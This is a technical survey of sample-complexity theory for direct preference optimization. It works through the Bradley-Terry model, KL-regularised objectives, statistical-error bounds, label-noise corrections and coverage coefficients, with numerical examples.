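# Sample-complexity guarantees for DPO-style alignment: from the statistical error of the preference loss to the quality of the policy

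## Preference data, the DPO loss and what a guarantee promises

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label recording which one a person or another model preferred. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function, similar to the one used in ordinary classification. Learning theorists have since proved sample-complexity guarantees for DPO, which state how many comparisons are enough to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of the best one available.

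### Prompts, responses and policies

In this theory, a language model is a policy π that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses, and π(a | x) is the probability of response a. A response is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Many of the proofs don't use this token structure. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat the whole response as one choice from a finite but very large set. This simplification is reasonable because the only randomness between tokens comes from the model's own sampling.

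Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the basic setting, in which a prompt comes from a fixed distribution, π_ref generates two responses independently, and an annotator picks one. Repeating this n times gives the dataset. Datasets used in practice are often built differently. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a small open model on it has no access to the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its own responses, and some of the theorems need them.

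### The Bradley-Terry model

To connect labels with quality, nearly all of this work assumes that each response has a true reward r(x, a), a number between 0 and some maximum R_max, which nobody observes directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the annotator prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a beats b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

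The function σ is the sigmoid. A reward difference Δ of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%.

The probability of each label depends only on the difference in reward between two responses, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. It also does not affect the choice among responses to that prompt, which depends only on reward differences.

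*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model holds exactly when the log-odds of the preferences sum to zero around every triangle of responses. This requires more than a consistent ranking. If annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time, and b to c 73% of the time, each preference has log-odds of 1, so the model requires them to prefer a to c 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, the annotators still rank the responses consistently, but no reward function reproduces all three percentages under the model. Cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, also break the condition; Song and colleagues rule them out by assumption.

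### From the regularised objective to the DPO loss

Comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a policy that maximises an estimated reward without restraint can end up exploiting its errors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that fill their answers with bold words or emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

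J_β(π) = E[ r(x, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) ].

Both averages run over prompts and over the responses that π itself generates. The second quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Some papers write 1/η instead.)

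This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix one prompt. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit under a single logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β · E[ log( π(a | x) / ( π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) ) ) ].

The inner denominator is nearly a policy, except that it does not sum to one over responses. Let Z(x) be its sum, and divide:

π_β(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

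In terms of this new policy, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_β is the only optimal policy. Any other policy has a lower objective value, by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the corresponding identity for sequences of decisions and traces it to papers from 2017 and 2020.

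Nobody can compute π_β directly, because r is unknown and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around both obstacles by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, a) = β log( π_β(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right makes sense for any policy π, not only the best one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward of π: the reward under which π would be the ideal policy, up to a shift for each prompt. The implicit reward difference between two responses is

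Δ_π(x, a, b) = β log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) − β log( π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x) ).

Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it has cancelled. What remains is to choose the policy whose implicit reward differences make the observed labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response and a⁻ for the other, this means minimising, over the n comparisons,

L(π) = −(1/n) · Σ log σ( Δ_π(x, a⁺, a⁻) ).

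The DPO loss is logistic regression with log-probability ratios as the scores. It requires no reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

The derivation shows only that the trained policy would be π_β if the implicit reward differences were right for every prompt and every pair of responses. Song and colleagues object that the familiar claim of equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes this pointwise accuracy, while supervised learning gives at best accuracy on average over the distribution that produced the data.

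### A worked example

The table compares the reference policy with two policies that training might produce, for one prompt where the annotator preferred a to b. It uses β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

| Policy | Probability of a | Probability of b | All other responses | Implicit reward difference | Predicted chance that a wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
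| π₁ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.139 | 53.5% | 0.626 |
| π₂ | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.139 | 53.5% | 0.626 |

For π₁, the ratios to the reference are 0.10/0.05 = 2 and 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. The implicit reward difference is 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.139. The sigmoid of that is 0.535, and the loss is −log 0.535 = 0.626.

π₁ still produces b twice as often as a, although its implicit reward ranks a higher. Wills and colleagues stress that DPO's prediction compares ratios to the reference, not raw probabilities. They also observe that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction, as happens in π₂. π₂ has the same loss as π₁, but it has moved a third of all the probability to other responses. This comparison carries no information about those, so they could be excellent or terrible.

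Because β is small in this example, the predicted preference stays close to 50% even though policy π₁ quadruples the odds of a relative to b. If the true reward difference were 1, so that annotators chose a 73% of the time, the ideal policy would have to multiply those odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Spread across a 200-token response, that is only about 5% per token. For the same reason, an error of only 0.1 in the implicit reward difference changes the relative odds by a factor of 2.7.

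### What a guarantee states

The policy class Π is the set of policies that training can reach, typically one network architecture with every possible setting of its weights. The trained policy, π̂, is the member of Π with the lowest DPO loss. Most theorems assume that Π is finite and measure its size by log|Π|. Real networks can satisfy this assumption. A network with d weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16d) settings, so log|Π| is at most about 11d, and a bound in terms of log|Π| is in effect a bound in terms of the number of parameters. Theorems usually also assume realizability, which means that Π contains the ideal regularised policy. By the formula for the implicit reward, this is equivalent to assuming that some policy in Π has the correct reward differences everywhere.

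A loss close to its minimum directly implies near-best prediction of preferences. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as how often a policy, compared with π_ref, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. They prove that this accuracy is within √2 × √(excess loss) of the best possible, where excess loss is the average loss minus the lowest average loss any predictor could reach. With an excess loss of 0.005, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. They add that high accuracy does not establish that a policy gives better responses, and π₂ in the table illustrates why.

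Guarantees about a policy's quality need a measure based on what the policy generates. The simplest is expected reward, J(π) = E[ r(x, a) ], with a drawn from π. The suboptimality of π̂ relative to a comparison policy π⋆ is J(π⋆) − J(π̂). Sample complexity is the number of preference comparisons that is enough to bring suboptimality below a chosen level ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance that the dataset is unrepresentative.

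A theorem by Huang and colleagues is a good model of the genre. It concerns χPO, a variant of DPO with a modified loss, and assumes realizability for that variant's own ideal policy. For a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ c · V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The theorem leaves the constant c unspecified. V_max bounds the implicit reward differences of every policy in the class, much as R_max bounds the true reward. C is a coverage coefficient, which is large when π⋆ favours responses that the data rarely contain. Because n is under a square root, halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. The required n grows only logarithmically with the number of policies in the class, so squaring that number roughly doubles it. The reward range has a far larger effect. Raising R_max from 1 to 2 multiplies the required n by e^4, about 55, even if V_max stays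 the same. The bound describes the worst case that the assumptions allow, and the actual shortfall on a given problem may be much smaller.

### Plain reward and the regularised objective

Huang and colleagues bound plain reward. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, bound J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂), which includes the KL penalty, as do Song and colleagues and Barla and colleagues. A policy can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

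For example, suppose one prompt has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With β = 1, the ideal regularised policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Its regularised suboptimality is zero, but its plain reward is 0.27 below the maximum. A policy that always gives the better response achieves the maximum plain reward but has a regularised suboptimality of 0.31. With β = 0.1, the ideal regularised policy gives the better response 99.995% of the time, and the two measures almost agree.

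A bound of one kind does yield a bound of the other. Directly from the definitions,

plain suboptimality ≤ regularised suboptimality + β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_ref).

If π⋆ is at most 1,000 times as likely as π_ref to give any response, the extra term can reach 0.1 × log 1,000 = 0.69 at β = 0.1, which is most of the scale when rewards run from 0 to 1. Only a smaller β reduces this term, however much data is collected. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small β partly for this reason, and they point out that translating the regularised bound is useless if that bound grows like e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

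The choice of objective also affects how fast error falls. Zhao and colleagues show that with the penalty and good coverage, the number of samples needed grows like 1/(βε) for small ε, compared with 1/ε² without the penalty. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 these come to 1,000 and 10,000, each multiplied by a term for the size of the class. The two expressions are equal at ε = β, so the advantage appears only for errors smaller than β. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, find the same two rates in a simpler problem, with finitely many prompts and responses and noisy ratings in place of comparisons. Regularised suboptimality falls like 1/n when the penalty is strong and like 1/√n when it is weak, and their lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. A 1/n rate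 for the regularised objective therefore doesn't show that an algorithm is better than one with a 1/√n rate for plain reward.

Some work mixes the regularised and unregularised criteria. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that in many practical settings the aim is to compete with the ideal regularised policy, but only on the unregularised outcome. It gives a separate lemma for each kind of suboptimality, and the regularised one needs an additional assumption to control the KL term.

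### The order of the argument

Nearly all the proofs start with the statistical error, ε_stat², which is the mean squared gap between implicit and true reward differences on pairs drawn in the same way as the data. Under realizability, this error shrinks as n grows. But it is an average over responses like those in the dataset, while suboptimality depends on the responses that π̂ and π⋆ generate. The second step therefore relates the error on the first distribution to the error on the second, using the coverage coefficient to bound how much larger the error can become. In the version by Song and colleagues, suboptimality is at most a constant times the coefficient times ε_stat.

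That coefficient can be very large, and for DPO it has to account for every policy in the class. Researchers have responded either by changing the loss, so that the data need to cover only the comparison policy, or by collecting new preference data during training. Both approaches still depend on assumptions about annotators and policy classes that may be false. Even when those assumptions hold, the numbers need checking, because a correct bound on plain suboptimality can still exceed R_max, the largest shortfall any policy could have.

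## Bounding the statistical error of the fitted loss

Write Δ⋆(x, a, b) = r(x, a) − r(x, b) for the true reward difference. When π_ref generates both responses, the statistical error is

ε_stat² = E[ ( Δ_π̂(x, a, b) − Δ⋆(x, a, b) )² ].

The square root, ε_stat, is in the same units as reward. If ε_stat is 0.1, the implicit reward differences are typically off by about 0.1 on pairs that π_ref generates.

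We cannot compute ε_stat² from the data because it depends on Δ⋆, which is unknown. We cannot infer it from the DPO loss either. Because labels are random, even a policy with exactly the right reward differences has a positive loss, which averages 0.582 per comparison if every pair has a true difference of 1. A measured loss of 0.60 could come from an imperfect policy, or from a perfect one evaluated on pairs with smaller true differences. However, theory can provide an upper bound on ε_stat² that holds with high probability.

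### Three uses of "error term"

Descriptions of these proofs can call three different things an error term. One is ε_stat² itself, which the proof bounds and training never computes.

Another is a squared-error term inside an idealised objective, which Xie and colleagues use to analyse XPO, their variant of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. The objective adds the mean squared gap between implicit and true reward differences to a term that rewards exploration. The ideal regularised policy scores zero on it, so a policy that minimised it would score zero or less, and the proof would be nearly finished. No one can minimise it, again because the true rewards are unknown, so the proof shows that minimising the actual logistic loss comes close to minimising the idealised objective.

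The remaining sense is a penalty or bonus that the developer adds to the training loss. In XPO this is a constant times the sum of log π(b | x) over responses b already sampled from π_ref. The developer can compute it because it involves only the policy's probabilities. It changes which policy training produces, whereas ε_stat² describes how accurate that policy is.

### From likelihood to preference probabilities

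DPO is maximum likelihood estimation because it picks the policy under which the observed labels are most probable. The first step in bounding ε_stat² is to show that this policy predicts preferences accurately. The second is to convert accurate preference predictions into accurate reward differences.

Let P_π(y) be the probability that policy π assigns to label y for a given pair, and P⋆(y) the true probability. A convenient measure of the gap between two such predictions, p and q, is the squared Hellinger distance:

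H² = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))².

It is zero when the predictions agree and always at least (p − q)². H²(π) denotes its average over pairs from π_ref.

For a fixed policy π, the ratio √(P_π(y)/P⋆(y)) for a single comparison averages 1 − H²(π)/2 over prompts, pairs and labels. The comparisons are independent, so the product of n such ratios has average (1 − H²(π)/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nH²(π)/2). The product is at least 1 exactly when the observed labels are at least as likely under P_π as under P⋆. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−nH²(π)/2).

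Now suppose H²(π) is greater than 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The chance that π matches the truth on the data is then below δ/|Π|. Adding up these chances over the whole class gives at most δ. Under realizability the true preferences are among the candidates, so the maximum likelihood policy always explains the data at least as well as they do. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

H²(π̂) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

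The bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the policy class because each bad policy's probability of fitting the data well shrinks exponentially with n. The argument requires realizability because otherwise the best available policy might explain the data worse than the true preference model does, and comparing the two would not bound the error.

The bound falls like 1/n, faster than the usual 1/√n rate for averages of random quantities. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives the reason in a closely related proof. The difference in log loss between a candidate and the truth is a log-likelihood ratio. Its mean is a KL divergence, which also controls its variance, so the difference is less noisy for candidates close to the truth.

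For example, suppose the true probability is 50% and a candidate predicts 51%. The average loss difference is only 0.0002, but its standard deviation is 0.02, so it takes about 10,000 comparisons to reduce the standard error to the size of the average difference. If the standard deviation were 1, it would take 25 million.

### From preference probabilities to reward differences

The second step inverts the sigmoid. A small error in a predicted probability becomes an error in the reward difference, multiplied by one over the sigmoid's slope. At a difference of Δ this multiplier is

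1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

It equals 4 at Δ = 0, 5.1 at Δ = 1, 22 at Δ = 3 and about 1,100 at Δ = 7. Once one response wins almost every time, the data give little information about how much better it is, which causes the exponential dependence on R_max.

The multiplier is exact only for tiny errors, and the fitted difference could be far from the true one. If the true difference is 3, the preferred response wins 95.3% of the time. Fitted differences of 10 and 20 both predict a win rate of nearly 100%, although the error in reward is larger by 10 in the second case. The bound therefore has to depend on V_max, the largest implicit reward difference that any policy in the class can have, though only linearly.

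A lemma by Huang and colleagues covers both effects. If true differences lie within R_max and implicit ones within V_max, with V_max ≥ R_max ≥ 1, then the gap between them is at most 4 e^(2R_max) V_max times the Hellinger distance. Squaring this and inserting the result of the first step gives

ε_stat² ≤ 32 · V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The paper states this bound with different powers in different places. The proof sketch in the main text has V_max e^(2R_max) in the bound on ε_stat². The main theorem has the same factor outside a square root, which corresponds to V_max² e^(4R_max) in the squared error. The formal lemma in the appendix, which is the version to rely on, gives 128 R_max² e^(4R_max) log(|Π|/δ)/n. The sketch seems to have used the factor for ε_stat in the bound on ε_stat², which makes the bound about 15 times too small when R_max = 1 and V_max = 2.

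The formal lemma contains R_max² in place of V_max² because of clipping. χPO, the variant of DPO that the lemma concerns, replaces any implicit reward difference above 2R_max with 2R_max, and any below −2R_max with −2R_max, before computing the loss. True differences never exceed R_max, so clipping leaves them alone. Setting V_max = 2R_max in the bound above gives the constant 128. (The published proof puts 2R_max in for the true range as well, which would produce e^(8R_max). The true range is R_max, and with that value the lemma is correct as stated.)

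V_max remains in the final guarantee despite clipping, because the policy that generates responses corresponds to the unclipped implicit reward. Huang and colleagues observe that wherever clipping applies, the clipped difference is 2R_max in size and the true difference is at most R_max, so the error is at least R_max. If the mean squared error is ε_stat², clipping can apply to at most a fraction ε_stat²/R_max² of pairs. On those pairs, the additional error from removing the clipping is at most V_max. Restoring the unclipped differences therefore multiplies the bound on the root mean squared error by at most 2V_max/R_max. The bound on the squared error then contains the factor V_max² e^(4R_max) again.

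### The numbers

The table assumes a class of 1,000 policies, δ = 0.05 and one million comparisons, so log(|Π|/δ) is 9.9. Both columns use V_max = 2R_max because the assumption V_max ≥ R_max would fail if V_max stayed at 2 when R_max rose to 3.

| Quantity | R_max = 1, V_max = 2 | R_max = 3, V_max = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| V_max² e^(4R_max) log(\|Π\|/δ)/n | 0.0022 | 58 |
| Square root of that | 0.047 | 7.6 |
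| Square root with the constant 32 restored | 0.26 | 43 |
| Bound on ε_stat if the sigmoid is inverted numerically | 0.023 | 0.079 |
| Largest error that the ranges allow | 3 | 9 |

Ignoring constants, the bound on the root error is about 0.047 for a reward range of 1, which would be accurate enough to be useful. For a range of 3, the bound is 7.6. This is worse than what is known before any training, because the reference policy's implicit reward differences are all zero and so its root error is at most 3. Reducing the bound to 0.047 at this range would take about 27 billion comparisons.

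Most of this deterioration comes from the algebra in the proof. The lemma multiplies the squared Hellinger distance by 3,500 in the left column and by 94 million in the right. A numerical search over the permitted ranges gives true worst-case multipliers of 27 and 313. With those multipliers the bound is informative in both columns, and matching the left column's accuracy at R_max = 3 takes about 12 million comparisons. The true multiplier still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than e^(4R_max). Practitioners applying the theorem to a particular dataset would do better to compute the multiplier numerically than to use the printed formula.

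### Finite and d-dimensional classes

A finite class keeps the proof short, and Huang and colleagues regard the extension to infinite classes as routine. The usual method covers the class with a fine grid of policies and applies the finite bound to the grid. If a policy has d parameters between −1 and 1, and each is rounded to the nearest 1/n, the grid has about (2n)^d members and log|Π| becomes roughly d log(2n). For d = 100 and a million comparisons, this is about 1,450, compared with 6.9 for a class of 1,000 policies. The bound on ε_stat² grows by a factor of nearly 150. The method also requires that policies with nearby parameters make similar predictions.

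*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for data that arrive one comparison at a time. Over T comparisons, the squared errors in reward differences sum to at most 2e log(N_R T/δ), where N_R measures the size of the class of reward functions. The average squared error therefore again falls as 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor.

In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of d fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. An example is a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. For this class, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that the estimation error is of order √(d/n). Some dependence on the dimension d seems unavoidable with fixed data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound that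 depends on both the dimension and the coverage of the data, and that applies to every method that learns from a fixed preference dataset, including DPO.

### Logistic or squared loss

A developer could also change the loss. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse DPO alongside several alternatives and attribute much of the difference between them to curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as predictions move away from the best ones. If the loss has curvature c and a policy's average loss is within ε of the minimum, then its mean squared error in reward differences is at most 2ε/c. When the loss is flat, c is small, and a policy can have nearly the minimum loss even if its reward differences are far from the true ones.

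The logistic loss has curvature σ′(Δ) at an implicit reward difference Δ, the same quantity whose inverse appeared above. The exponential factor therefore reflects the loss's low curvature when |Δ| is large. IPO, another method for training on comparisons, uses a squared loss on the implicit reward difference, which has curvature 2 everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the squared loss for this reason.

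They tested this by fine-tuning a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra judging its summaries against those of the starting model. Both losses improved the summaries at a similar pace at first, but the logistic versions peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss versions stayed level. By the end of the DPO run, the implicit reward difference averaged about 7.3 (a log-ratio difference of 73, times β = 0.1), where the curvature of the logistic loss is 0.00066. For the squared loss, the average difference was about 2.3. The experiment shows that DPO can push a policy into the region where its loss is nearly flat, and that V_max must have been at least 7.3 in that run. It is weaker evidence that the low curvature caused the collapse, because the two losses used different values of β and the probabilities of both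 the preferred and the rejected responses were falling sharply at the same time.

The squared loss in effect gets its constant curvature by estimating something other than the Bradley-Terry reward, a drawback that the curvature constant does not reflect. Its best prediction for a pair is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the first response wins. A policy can match this for every pair only if these values add up along chains of responses, and under the Bradley-Terry model they do not. Take three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The target is 0.46 for each neighbouring pair, which implies 0.92 for the outer pair, but the outer pair's target is 0.76. No policy can fit all three, so realizability fails and the bound no longer applies in its basic form. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic.

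Log loss can have a better statistical guarantee than squared loss. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies offline reinforcement learning, where the data contain costs rather than comparisons. With squared loss, the error falls like 1/√n. With log loss, the bound is never worse, and it falls like 1/n when the comparison policy's expected cost is close to zero. The result does not carry over directly to DPO, but it shows that curvature alone is not enough to determine which of two losses is statistically better.

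### Flipped labels

The derivation so far assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Chowdhury and colleagues suppose instead that each label is reversed with probability q below one half, independently of everything else. A response that should win with probability p then appears to win with probability q + (1 − 2q)p.

Ordinary DPO fits these distorted probabilities, and more data does not correct the mistake. With q = 0.1, a true reward difference of 1 looks like 0.78 and a difference of 3 looks like 1.83. No difference can look greater than 2.2, because even a perfect response appears to lose 10% of the time.

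Their remedy, robust DPO, changes the loss. Write L for the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L′ for the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO minimises the average of

[ (1 − q) L − q L′ ] / (1 − 2q).

The robust loss equals the clean DPO loss on average. Suppose the correct label gives loss A and the reversed label gives loss B. With probability 1 − q the recorded label is correct, and the formula gives [(1 − q)A − qB]/(1 − 2q). With probability q it is wrong, and A and B swap places. On average, the terms in B cancel and the coefficient of A is ((1 − q)² − q²)/(1 − 2q) = 1. Conservative DPO, a popular alternative, adds the two losses with weights 1 − q and q, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that it remains biased.

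The correction makes the loss noisier. For log-linear policies, the error bound becomes √(d/n)/(1 − 2q), so the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². That factor is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are flipped, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, DPO's performance fell as label noise increased, and robust DPO's fell less.

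Two assumptions limit the result. The first is that q is known and equal for every comparison. In practice the authors tune it by cross-validation, and real annotators presumably make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. The second is that the implicit rewards are bounded, which matters more than before because L′ enters with a minus sign. A policy can therefore lower the robust loss on a single comparison without bound by increasing its implicit reward difference, whereas the ordinary DPO loss cannot go below zero.

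### Whether the exponential factor is avoidable

Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both describe exponential dependence on R_max as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. For one version of the problem this is right. Suppose annotators compare the same two responses m times. The fraction of wins has variance σ′(Δ)/m, because σ′(Δ) equals p(1 − p). Dividing by the squared slope gives the variance of the estimated reward difference:

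( 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ) ) / m.

No unbiased estimate can improve on this. Estimating a reward difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons, a difference of 3 takes about 2,200, and a difference of 7 takes about 110,000. The number of comparisons grows exponentially, but as e^(R_max) rather than e^(4R_max).

Comparing the two responses directly is not the only option, however. Suppose six other responses are available, spaced evenly between the best and the worst so that each step is a difference of 1. Splitting the comparisons equally among the seven steps and adding up the estimates gives a variance of about 249/m, against 1,100/m for the direct comparison. With steps of fixed size, the variance grows like the square of the total difference. (For a total difference of 3 the direct comparison is still better.)

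In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into an algorithm for settings where the developer can collect new comparisons. They point out that several existing methods compare a response from the current policy with one from π_ref. As training succeeds, the current policy wins nearly every comparison, so the labels stop being informative. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. Each stage compares responses from the current policy with responses from a fixed policy, and the resulting policy becomes the fixed policy for the next stage.

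The proof uses two facts. First, a stage yields a policy better than its opponent by a constant amount, even when the opponent is weak. Second, once the policy's responses exceed the opponent's in reward by at most 1, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win probability, with no exponential factor. The method needs on the order of d R_max⁷ log(|R|/δ)/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and ε is the permitted shortfall in plain reward. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes.

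This disproves the conjecture that every algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in R_max. The practical gain is harder to judge. R_max⁷ is far below e^(4R_max), but it stays above e^(R_max) until R_max passes about 22. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Chen and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for repeated rounds of DPO. These experiments used a simplified bonus and did not vary the reward range, so they do not test how the number of samples grows with R_max.

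In a separate experiment, the win rate against the starting model after two rounds of DPO was almost the same whether the second response came from π_ref (86.8%) or from the current policy (87.0%). The average reward, however, was higher with the current policy (−3.35) than with π_ref (−4.09), an improvement that win rates against a weak opponent no longer reflected.

A different exponential, e^(1/β), appears in worst-case proofs cited by *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. These show that a learner starting from a given policy may need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, even if it can collect new data. The cause is poor coverage, meaning that the starting policy almost never produces the best responses. SE-POPO's guarantee does not contradict those proofs, because it assumes a moderate KL divergence between the best policy and π_ref.

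With a fixed dataset, the developer cannot choose which responses to compare as training proceeds, so the effect of the exponential factor depends on the pairs already collected. If π_ref tends to produce responses of similar quality, most comparisons fall where the sigmoid is steep, and the worst-case multiplier applies to only a few.

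## Converting the error into a suboptimality bound with fixed data

The statistical error ε_stat measures accuracy on pairs of responses that π_ref generates, but users of the trained model see responses from π̂. Song and colleagues connect the two with a proof of a few lines.

### The three moves

The proof starts from the fact that π̂ is the best policy for its own implicit reward. Call that reward r̂, and let Ĵ be the regularised objective with r̂ in place of r. Substituting r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref) gives Ĵ(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π̂), which is zero for π̂ and negative for every other policy. The trained policy can therefore lose to a comparison policy π⋆ only because r̂ and the true reward disagree. Subtracting one objective from the other gives

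J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = E[ Δ⋆(x, a, b) − Δ_π̂(x, a, b) ] − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂),

where a comes from π⋆ and b from π̂. The last term can only reduce the total, so dropping it leaves an upper bound. What remains is large if the implicit reward undervalues the responses of π⋆ or overvalues those of π̂. Overvaluing is the greater danger, because π̂ favours exactly the responses that its implicit reward overvalues.

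By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The suboptimality is therefore at most

√E[ ( Δ⋆(x, a, b) − Δ_π̂(x, a, b) )² ].

This is the same squared gap as in ε_stat², but averaged over responses from π⋆ and π̂. To return to the data, weight each pair from π_ref by the product of two ratios, π⋆(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) and π̂(b | x)/π_ref(b | x). If neither ratio ever exceeds C, the change of distribution multiplies the mean square by at most C², and

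J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C · ε_stat.

Song and colleagues state the result as O(C_glo √ε_dpo), where C_glo is the largest ratio any policy can reach and ε_dpo is the mean squared error in the rewards of single responses. The mean squared error in the reward difference between two independent responses is at most 2ε_dpo, so the O notation omits a factor of at most √2.

In the example with a million comparisons and R_max = 1, the root error was 0.047, so if C = 4, the bound is 0.19. The reference policy falls short of the ideal regularised policy by at most 1, so a bound of 0.19 would be informative. But 0.047 omits a constant, and including it raises the bound to 1.05, which is too large to show that training improved on π_ref. With the smaller root error from inverting the sigmoid numerically, the bound is 0.09.

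### Coverage coefficients

C is a coverage coefficient, which the literature defines in several ways. Suppose that for one prompt, π_ref assigns probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to responses a, b and c, while π⋆ assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratios of π⋆ to π_ref are then 4, 1 and 0.4.

| Coefficient | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy, maximum | Largest ratio π⋆/π_ref | 4 |
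| Single-policy, average | Mean of π⋆/π_ref over responses from π⋆ | 2.08 |
| All-policy (global) | Largest ratio π/π_ref for any policy π | 10 |
| KL-ball | Largest ratio π/π_ref for any π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 0.5 | 4.95 |

The global coefficient is 10 because a policy could always give response a, which π_ref gives a tenth of the time. If the policy class contained every possible policy, this coefficient would be at least the number of possible responses. For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is more than 10^939. A useful bound therefore needs a much smaller class, or a way to exclude most of the policies in the full one.

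The proof needs the data to cover two policies, π⋆ and π̂. If C_⋆ and C_π̂ are their maximum ratios, the factor in front of ε_stat is √(C_⋆ · C_π̂). A developer might reasonably hope that the data cover a good comparison policy, but π̂ is unknown before training. The basic theorem for DPO therefore requires all-policy coverage, because a guarantee stated in advance has to hold for every policy that training might return.

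The average ratio can replace the maximum if we change the distribution before applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example, if both policies have an average ratio of 2.08, the bound falls from 0.19 to 0.10.

When a different model generated the responses, its probabilities replace those of π_ref in the denominators. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* that finite coverage of the ideal regularised policy must then be assumed. Data from π_ref guarantee it, because that policy gives only responses that π_ref can give.

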